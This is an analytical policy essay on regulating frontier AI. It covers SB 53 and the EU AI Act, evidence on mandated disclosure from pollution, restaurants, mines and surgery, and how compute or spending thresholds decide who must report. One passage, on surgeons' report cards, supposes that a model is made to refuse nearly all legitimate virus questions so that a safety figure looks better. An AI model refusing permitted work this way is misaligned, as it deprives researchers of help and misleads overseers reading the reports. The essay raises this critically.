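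All five programs keep the people who assess the evidence apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and near misses, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics alleged that officials had resisted the board's advice. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on agencies. Officials disliked it because changing a rule can look weak, firms may delay complying with a rule they expect to disappear, and agency budgets barely covered new rules.

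Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, report that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing regulations, but progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between a review's purpose and the institution conducting it. The purpose may be to decide whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons about regulating in general. Comparing a rule's predicted costs and benefits with the actual results serves the last purpose, but an agency defending its own rule has little reason to publicize a bad forecast.

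Responsive regulation addresses a different problem, how hard to press a particular firm. Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They described a pyramid that starts with persuasion at the base and rises through warnings, civil fines, and criminal penalties to suspension or loss of the firm's license. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Punishing a well-meaning firm breeds resentment, but firms may exploit a regulator that never punishes, so persuasion works better when everyone knows that severe penalties are available.

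Under management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to plan how to meet a public goal but lets it choose the means. Food processors, for example, identify the points where contamination is most likely and decide how to control each one. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) present this as a third option besides the two that scholars had usually considered, which were rules that require a particular technology and rules that require a particular result. It suits industries whose firms differ widely and whose results are hard to measure, both of which are true of frontier AI. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that it is often unclear what counts as good management, and that regulators must intervene at several stages of production, so collecting the plans is not enough.

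| Approach | Who learns | What changes | Why firms cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentalist | Participants, by comparing results | Goals, measures and rules | Peer pressure and fear of the fallback |
| Planned adaptive | Government reviewers and the researchers they fund | The rule, after a planned review | The current rule stays in force |
| Responsive | The official dealing with each firm | How severely the regulator treats that firm | Penalties rise if the firm resists |
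| Management-based | Each firm, about its own operations | The firm's plan | The regulator inspects the plan and how the firm carries it out |

A legislature could combine these approaches by requiring each AI developer to write a safety plan, having an agency compare the plans, scheduling a review of the law, and giving the enforcer a range of penalties. The combination matters because, under management-based regulation alone, each company may learn its own separate lessons while the government learns nothing.

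### The AI laws and the learning cycle

SB 53 is closest to management-based regulation, because each large developer writes the safety framework it must follow. The act gives developers all the freedom to choose their means that experimentalist regulation calls for, but the rest of the experimentalist cycle is much less complete.

SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but hardly sets a goal. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or set a date for reducing it. The EU Water Framework Directive's goal of "good status" was also vague, but it obliged European governments to find a way to measure it and to reach it by 2015, whereas SB 53 gives no one a similar duty.

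Developers' reports are hard to compare. One company might give its model ten attempts to break into a practice network, and another might give it a hundred, with better tools. Both could publish a success rate of 20%, but the figures would mean different things. Citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that voluntary company frameworks differ in scope, thresholds and enforceability. SB 53 requires frameworks but does not ensure that they are comparable.

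California also splits the work among three state bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish an aggregated, anonymized summary of them each year from 2027. This begins to pool results, but readers won't be able to tell which developers had fewer incidents or why. No state office has INPO's task of finding the causes, circulating the lessons and checking whether companies have acted on them. The audits that Illinois will require won't fill this gap, because auditors will examine each company against its own framework without comparing it with other companies.

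The fallback is the weakest part of SB 53. The maximum penalty per violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. The state has no license to suspend, so it lacks the severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Because the act holds developers to the tests they have promised, it also gives them a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises only to "assess risks appropriately" has given the attorney general little to enforce. Where a framework is vague, the developer may by default do as it likes. Ayres and Gertner would have chosen a default strict enough that developers would rather be precise. The law could, for instance, apply a demanding state-written test to any developer whose framework doesn't name one of its own.

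The EU does better on this point. As passed in 2024, the AI Act allowed the European Commission to write common rules if the Code of Practice wasn't ready by August 2025 or proved inadequate. Companies helping to draft the Code therefore knew that if it failed, the Commission might impose rules they liked less. The act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. These are workable sanctions more than a penalty default in Sabel and Zeitlin's strict sense, but they give companies a reason to engage.

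The Code also sets firmer goals, since signatories must manage risks as well as describe them. One regulator, the AI Office, sees reports from developers across the EU market, so it is better placed than any single American state to compare them. The office still has to make those comparisons, though, and the Code gives developers considerable freedom over their tests, which can make that harder.

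| Step | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional goal | Weak: topics to cover, no target | Partial: duty to manage risks, minimum security aim |
| Discretion over means | Strong | Strong, within the Code's commitments |
| Reporting | Present | Present |
| Comparable measures | Missing | Mostly missing |
| A body that pools results | Partial: yearly incident summary | Partial: one office receives the reports |
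| Revision | Yearly recommendations; the legislature must act | The Commission can adjust some thresholds itself |
| Credible fallback | Weak: small fines | Stronger: large fines, withdrawal from the market |

The American states are also experimenting, though nobody planned it. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and only Illinois will require audits. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* describes a hierarchy of regulatory learning whose top level is rules designed so that an agency can test and readjust them. The differences between states could provide such a test if somebody collected results from each state in the same form. Dorf and Sabel would have a federal agency do this, but no federal law assigns the job to one.

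### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies related ideas to frontier AI. A principle might say that models should be safe and secure, while a rule might specify exactly how to test them. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, but writing some requirements as rules from the start. It also recommends watching closely how developers apply the principles and urgently building up the regulator's skills. The law should then probably become more specific over time, at a different pace for each requirement.

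California's SB 53 is less demanding than the first stage of this plan. Schuett and colleagues would require developers to follow high-level safety principles, with regulators and third parties closely supervising how they do it. SB 53 instead requires developers to explain their approach and keep to it, so a developer could comply by honestly describing a poor approach and following it.

The plan rests on seven stated assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly; many safety practices are still new; developers are best placed to improve those practices; developers' incentives don't match the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules; and developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions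 may reasonably prefer more rules.

The assumptions about regulators are in tension. An office that knows too little to write a test for hacking ability may also know too little to recognize a bad one. Judging a test is still usually easier than designing one, particularly if the office can compare several companies' methods. A principles-based law therefore needs such comparison more than a rules-based law does. The assumption about uncertainty is the most plausible of the seven, because the companies concerned have large legal departments, but it would fail if the law covered small developers.

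Rolling best-practice rules are one way to move from principles to rules. Suppose three of six developers give outside testers a version of each model without its usual safeguards. If a regulator found that this revealed more dangers, it could require the other three to do the same within a year. It wouldn't have to invent the practice or guess whether it was feasible. But this method can't produce a rule stricter than the best company's current practice, so it won't help if the whole industry is careless.

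### Objections and replies

Experimentalism relies on trying things, and some AI mistakes may be too harmful to risk. Dorf and Sabel want to make it hard to stop an experiment "simply by imagining possible harms". That is sensible for a new school curriculum but not for the release of a model that might help someone start an epidemic. But when a product's first failures would be catastrophic, they say its producers should identify where hazards could arise, monitor each point, and adopt the best precautions from the outset. Applied to AI, this means experimenting with tests and safeguards before release and having some safety rules in force while the learning continues.

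Weak regulators are a more practical difficulty. Dorf and Sabel answer that an agency doesn't need to know the solution, because it can organize comparisons among those who do. They add that legislatures can fund bodies that would otherwise be too disorganized to take part. Sabel and Zeitlin make a similar argument, drawn from other scholars, that only peers know enough to evaluate an expert's explanation. In Europe, those peers were mostly national officials with little to gain from another country's failure. AI developers reviewing one another might be too harsh on rivals, or might agree to be lenient with each other. An independent organization would therefore have to employ the experts, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

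The same closeness to industry creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. If companies choose the measures, they will choose ones that make them look good. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. Dorf and Sabel would give citizens a legal right to participate. They also rely on rivalry between companies, since a company that does well under a tougher measure has reason to propose it. That rivalry may not be enough with only a handful of frontier developers.

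Companies and courts also need to know what the law is, and someone who must comply with a rule today can fairly ask why if officials may drop it next year. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that a duty to justify one's choices to informed critics also restrains arbitrary power, and does so better than fixed rules when circumstances change. Their argument is more convincing for government bodies than for a company facing a fine, which can hardly defend itself without knowing what was expected. A legislature can answer much of the objection by keeping each rule binding until a scheduled review and applying changes only to later conduct. McCray and colleagues think instability is a real drawback and suggest reserving planned adaptation for areas where major facts are uncertain or the stakes are very high, both of which are true of frontier AI.

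Critics also doubt that experimentalism is as widespread or as effective as its supporters believe. Martin Rhodes, in a review of *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, notes much disagreement about how common it is even within the EU. Sabel and Zeitlin admit that the evidence didn't allow a comprehensive assessment of results, and they described the institutions largely as their designers meant them to work. The evidence from nuclear power and air pollution is better, but scholars picked out those cases as successes. When McCray and colleagues searched American regulation, they found far more abandoned reviews than working ones.

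The last objection is that experts end up making decisions that belong to elected representatives. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that public peer review weakens the authority of experts, because citizens can watch them disagree and ask why their own government rejected something that worked elsewhere. They add that this doesn't automatically produce democratic outcomes. Their answer also depends on the comparisons being public. INPO kept its plant evaluations from the public, and although Dorf and Sabel admired its results, they thought that by doing so it underestimated citizens' ability to deliberate about danger. California's confidential summaries of internal risk raise the same problem, since voters can't ask why one laboratory is more careful than another if only a state office knows about the difference.

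## What disclosure changes by itself

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, so any improvement in safety has to come from how people react to the reports. Companies sometimes change before anyone else reacts. A manufacturer that must publish its pollution figures may cut pollution in advance to avoid a bad headline, or may discover while filling out the form how much material it wastes. Otherwise the pressure must come from customers, investors, journalists or officials who read the report. Researchers have looked for these effects in factories, restaurants, mines and hospitals, and their findings range from fewer injuries to worse care for the sickest patients.

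### Why silence can count as bad news

In theory, companies would disclose even without a law, one after another, starting with the best. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose three companies have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company earned which, and they pay in proportion to the safety they expect. If all three companies stay silent, customers treat each as a 60, the average. The company with 90 therefore publishes its score. Customers can now work out that the two silent companies average 45, so the company with 60 publishes too. Customers then know that the last company scored 30, although it has published nothing. The same reasoning works for any number of companies, since any company that scores above the average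 of the silent group gains by publishing.

The argument that companies will behave this way depends on several assumptions, most of which fit frontier AI poorly. If companies did behave this way, a government would only have to punish false statements.

One assumption is that disclosure is free. Suppose publishing loses a company the equivalent of 20 points, through staff time or secrets revealed to rivals. The company with 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 70 instead of 60. The company with 60 would end up with 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so the unraveling stops after one step.

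Customers must also know that a silent company has a result to hide. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of never having run the test, and that the three scores are equally likely. A silent company may then be hiding a 30 or may not know its score, so customers would reasonably assume a score of 52.5. A company that knows its model scores 30 does much better by keeping quiet. This is a good reason for a law to require the test as well as the publication of its result, since a company that must run the test can't claim not to know its score.

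Even when customers know that a company is withholding a result, they may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory games in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the other players then guessed too high. Customers must also trust what companies publish and agree on which results are better, which is difficult when each developer designs its own tests.

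The weakest assumption for frontier AI is that customers will pay for this kind of safety. Someone who uses a model to write software gains almost nothing from its inability to help a stranger make a biological weapon, so even a fully informed customer might choose a cheaper or more capable model.

### What AI developers publish voluntarily

Developers seem to disclose much less than unraveling would predict. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures, from the computing power used in training to tests for risk before release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. California's law had not yet taken effect, and the EU's law requires little public disclosure, so the scores mostly reflect what companies chose to publish.

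Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while reports of its risks can invite lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily check the capability scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

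Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached agreed to submit a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before. One that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues scored six of the others, including xAI, from public documents. They chose xAI for its position at the technical frontier, which a company can evidently reach while disclosing very little.

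The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how much disclosure declined. Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made some of the others stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company also earns as much credit toward its total score for publishing its organization chart as for testing risks before release. The five questions on risk are more relevant to frontier safety laws. IBM satisfied all five, OpenAI and Anthropic three each, Google and Meta one each, and xAI none.

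The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think these customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This can't be the full explanation, since Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39. The largest developers ranked in the middle, perhaps because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The ranking itself led to some disclosure, as companies clarified or added information after Wan and colleagues sent out preliminary scores, and the average rose by almost ten points.

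### How a report leads to action

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, including nutrition labels and school report cards. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. They explain a policy's success or failure with what they call the action cycle. People have to notice the information, understand it, and do something differently because of it. The company that disclosed it then has to notice the change, understand the reason for it, and improve.

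The cycle fails if any of these steps fails. In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, another chapter, Fung and colleagues describe a proposal to halve medical errors in American hospitals in five years. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that hospitals disclose errors that caused death or serious injury. New national rules seemed unlikely to help because the errors and their causes varied so much. The committee instead expected patients to choose safer hospitals and managers to reduce errors to keep their patients. But a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals, and one whose insurance covers only one local hospital can't easily go elsewhere. For those patients the cycle fails at the third step, even if the report is accurate.

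Fung and colleagues argue that when and where people see information matters as much as its accuracy. Diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant's window as they decide whether to go in, but hardly any of them see the same inspection result on a government website. Companies also look for loopholes, so a disclosure rule that worked when it was new may stop working if nobody updates it.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

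The best-known attempt to change companies' behavior through disclosure followed two chemical leaks. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospitals. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, mainly to prepare towns for such accidents. In *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Graham and Miller (2001) explain that a last-minute addition also required manufacturers to report their routine toxic chemical releases, most of which were legal.

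Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in the addition, which looked weak beside pollution limits with strict penalties. But federal regulators were setting those limits very slowly. By 1986, they had final testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had restricted just one class of chemicals as an unreasonable risk. In practice, the alternative to disclosure was often no rule, as it is with frontier AI.

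Each plant had to report every listed chemical separately on a standard form, and the EPA put the results in a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. This let people compare plants. In 1988, before the first national figures came out, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

The EPA released those figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) compared the companies' share prices with what the wider market's movement would have predicted. On the day their figures came out, the companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Investors presumably knew already that chemical plants polluted, but not how much. The average loss was small for a large manufacturer, though, and a one-day fall in share price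 doesn't show that a company later polluted less.

#### How much did pollution fall?

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout. Most of the fall came by 1993, when releases were already down 37%. EPA officials told Graham and Miller that companies had made the cheap changes first and that a growing economy made later cuts harder.

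Disclosure wasn't the only reason for the decline. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air emissions, which accounted for more than half of all releases. Discharges into rivers and lakes fell by 66%, but three pulp and paper mills were responsible for 40% of that reduction. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed equipment under a settlement with the EPA. Between 1991 and 1999, releases fell by 28% even though total toxic waste rose by 5%, because plants recycled and treated more of their waste. That is still an improvement, especially since factory output grew by 48% over the same period.

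Some of the reduction appeared only in the reports. A plant that uses a listed chemical without manufacturing or processing it has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds in a year. For example, a plant might use 10,200 pounds of a solvent one year and release 2,000 pounds of it into the air, then use 9,950 pounds the next year and release 1,950. Its pollution would fall by 2.5%, but it would no longer have to report, so anyone who read the missing entry as zero would see a fall of 100%.

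In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) used data from a similar program in Massachusetts to estimate how much this matters. Up to 40% of the decline in reported releases there may have come from plants that dropped below a threshold and stopped reporting. Sorting plants into four groups by their releases could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. These estimates are upper limits for one state, so they can't be applied directly to the national decline, but they make the 46% figure much less impressive.

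Plants also estimate many of their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared plants' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the readings. They also tested both sets of data against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural data sets about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and less than 5% begin with 9. Made-up or carelessly estimated numbers often break this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed it but the plants' reports did not, which suggests that the reports were inaccurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found evidence that the lead reports had become more accurate.

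#### Who put pressure on the plants?

The inventory's supporters expected citizens to use it, and some did. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to set up. Visitors could enter a zip code, see a ranked list of local polluters, and send a ready-made fax to a company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to make further cuts. The data had already been public for nine years, but before Scorecard, a reporter or campaigner needed months to produce such a ranking.

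Local newspapers helped too. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) found that, among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions. Findings about households are more mixed. Earlier researchers had found that people did not act on the inventory, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that new data led people to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

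Governments may have been the most important readers of the inventory. The economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* and concluded that if the inventory led them to clean up, it was most likely because state and local officials used the data. She also thinks people credit the inventory with some improvements that ordinary regulation caused. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a limit on a common pollutant may release fewer toxic chemicals as a side effect, and that reduction can be mistaken for a result of disclosure when it appears in the inventory.

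The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by much less than 46%. It was also easy to weaken. In 2006 the EPA let more plants file a shorter form that left out details of their releases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that many communities could lose information. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

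### Restaurants, mines and surgeons

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. A restaurant received an A for an inspection score of at least 90, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used the fact that cities within the county adopted the requirement at different times to examine its effects. Inspection scores rose, and diners began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Every step of the action cycle appeared to work, and the study became a standard argument for disclosure.

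In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader discredited the most important of those results, the evidence that fewer people became ill. They repeated the analysis with more hospital records and with new data on illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, though inspectors who knew what a B would cost an owner may also have become more generous around a score of 90.

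The evidence from mining is better. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find those records on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners gave up some output to improve safety.

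Share prices and mutual fund holdings responded to the reports, so Christensen and his colleagues think the most likely explanation is that investors became more aware of safety. An explosion had killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in West Virginia earlier in 2010, which might also have put more pressure on listed companies than on others. Mines also already had binding safety rules and government inspectors. The companies mostly disclosed violations of those rules, so the result shows that publicity can strengthen safety rules, but not that it can replace them.

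Report cards on heart surgery show that disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, both for hospitals and for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustments miss. A surgeon could therefore lower their published death rate by turning away the riskiest patients, even if their surgery didn't improve.

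David Dranove and three colleagues tested for this in 2003, using the records of elderly heart patients across the country from 1987 to 1994. Compared with other states, the group of patients having bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% healthier, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, with more of the difficult cases going to teaching hospitals. But costs rose overall and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

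Similarly, if a law made an AI developer publish how often its model helps with dangerous biology, the developer could lower the figure by having the model refuse nearly every question about viruses. Vaccine researchers would then lose a useful tool, and the published result would look like progress on safety. The developer could also choose easier tests. Publishing how often the model wrongly refuses legitimate requests, alongside how often it helps with dangerous ones, would make excessive refusals more visible.

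### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider discuss disclosure laws that try to help people with unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. They think most of these laws fail. To work, the laws need legislators to identify what people need to know, companies to explain it clearly, and people to read, understand and use it, all of which are difficult to do well.

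Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the last group is the most likely to fail. Many people would rather ask someone they trust than study a form, and even those who wanted to read everything could not. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and people receive many others in the same week. Shortening the form often doesn't help, because the decision is still complicated and the missing details may matter. They also think legislators keep passing these laws because disclosure costs the government little, offends almost nobody and lets legislators say they have acted. When disclosure fails, the usual response is to require more of it.

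This argument is strong against expecting the public to protect itself by reading long system cards, but weaker against the Toxics Release Inventory or the mine-safety reports, where specialists did most of the reading. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with people who must make a choice for themselves, and people signing up for a chatbot don't have to choose how much risk of an AI-enabled epidemic to accept. But their point about quantity applies to government offices, and it matches Reason Foundation's worry about California's quarterly filings.

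### Who could act on AI disclosures

Ordinary users of AI are unlikely to provide much pressure. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of AI tools, 94 people who build them and 56 people who work on AI policy. Only 29% of the users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policy group. Users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did. Participants came from a paid online panel and personal contacts, so the figures don't represent the general public, but the difference between the groups is large.

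Users mostly asked for other information, including sources they could check and some sign of how confident the system was in its answer. When Smith and colleagues described someone asking a chatbot about a health problem, 44% of users ranked a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, up from 12% in a low-stakes example. California's transparency reports must list a model's intended uses and restrictions, but a patient would have to leave the conversation to find the report. The dangers that frontier laws address also fall mostly on people other than the user.

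Businesses that buy AI models are better placed to act on disclosures because they employ lawyers and engineers who can read a technical report, and a large customer can ask for changes before signing a contract. They will mainly ask about the risks they would bear themselves, such as leaked data or faulty code. A bank might well insist on evidence that an AI agent won't delete its records, but it has less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. Insurers have a broader interest if they would have to pay for the damage.

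Investors reacted to both the pollution figures and the mine-safety records, but they had shares they could sell. Publicly traded companies produced almost three-quarters of the pollution in Hamilton's data. When Wan and colleagues scored AI developers in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so a bad safety report could not affect their share prices. Investors in a fast-growing AI company may also see evidence of dangerous abilities as good news, because a model that can break into computer systems is probably also good at ordinary programming.

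Journalists, academics and advocacy groups could do for AI what Scorecard did for pollution, but they would need comparable data from each company. Scorecard could rank thousands of plants only because the law made them all fill in the same form. AI developers don't yet have a common form. Wan and colleagues needed a year to produce their index, and it measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are.

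That leaves government officials, who were also the most likely users of the pollution data in Bui's study. They have a reason to care about harm to people who never bought the product, and unlike customers, they can take steps such as warning hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, paying for defenses or proposing a safety rule. Most of the policy specialists in Smith and colleagues' survey already knew about system cards, but that doesn't mean they could judge the tests in them.

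## Choosing who must report and what they must report

California used two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, to decide who must report, and it let developers decide most of what the reports contain. Officials will get reports about the wrong models if a law's thresholds miss the most capable ones, and they won't be able to compare test results if the law accepts any description of a test.

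### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It needs to know how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model will train on and how many active parameters the model has. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for any given token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to predict the next token and four to adjust the model afterward.

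Suppose a model has one trillion (10^12) active parameters and learns from 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. This first stage, called pretraining, takes

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is 10% below California's threshold. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If that takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the line.

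SB 53's definition of a frontier model, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Including later training once made little difference. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that when compute thresholds first appeared, experts thought pretraining took about 99% of the total. By mid-2025, industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total, and in the example it is 18%.

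Other cases are less clear. Many developers train on text that another model wrote. Suppose later training takes only 5 × 10^24 operations, but an older model of the same size wrote 5 trillion of the training tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so producing that text took 10^25 operations. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if the state counts the writing and 9.5 × 10^25 if it doesn't, and SB 53 doesn't specify which total applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about failed training runs and about models whose design came from another model. Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer near the threshold has reason to pick the one that keeps its total below it.

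A more serious problem is that some of the best models may no longer need 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer, in many cases far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another participant in that discussion replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most".

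This exposes a gap in SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training one model above the compute threshold, but it must publish a transparency report only for each new frontier model. The act could therefore cover a company without requiring it to report on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model were the best in the world. Readers lose little for now because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but California passed the act because it didn't want to rely on companies' goodwill.

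Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU's figure. That would cover many of the models the current threshold misses, though perhaps not for long. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold ten times lower would offset about two years of that decline.

### Revenue, capability and the whole developer

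A California Assembly committee added the revenue test for a different reason, to avoid overburdening startups, according to the Assembly's analysis of the July 2025 draft. The committee set the threshold at $100 million, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Only developers above that figure have the act's full duties. The National Law Review notes that the test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid those duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

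Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. But the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no civil penalty for smaller ones that fail to do so.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A new laboratory might raise $2 billion from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in February doesn't count as "large" until the following January.

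A capability threshold would cover any model that can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. This seems more direct, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether the law applies, and a developer that doesn't want to report can choose not to test. Experts also disagree about which results should count as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an important purpose of frontier regulation is to gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear, and a law can't do that if it applies only after they appear.

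One proposal would apply reporting rules to the developer as a whole, using a measure such as its total annual spending on AI research or computing power. It estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Its main example of why the rules shouldn't be based on individual models is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024. The model was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The proposal also notes that a system's abilities depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it gets while answering. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, don't concern any particular model.

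The invented developers below show how the tests differ. The spending threshold of $1 billion a year is only an illustration.

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 | SB 53's full duties | Dangerous test result | AI spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 3 × 10^26 model | Covered | Covered | Covered, if it tests | Covered |
| Large laboratory, no model above 9 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Covered, if it tests | Covered |
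| New laboratory with $2 billion to spend and no revenue, 3 × 10^26 model | Covered | Missed | Covered, if it tests | Covered |
| Small company with a cheap but dangerous biology model | Missed | Missed | Covered, if it tests | Missed |
| Carmaker spending $2 billion on driving software | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered for no good reason |

A spending threshold works best for the second and third developers, which are the hardest cases for California's law. Companies could dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research, but accountants already deal with questions like that. Limiting the law to developers of general-purpose models would easily exclude the carmaker. A Michigan bill that the Reason Foundation describes uses a spending threshold and no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, provided that one model accounted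 for $5 million or more.

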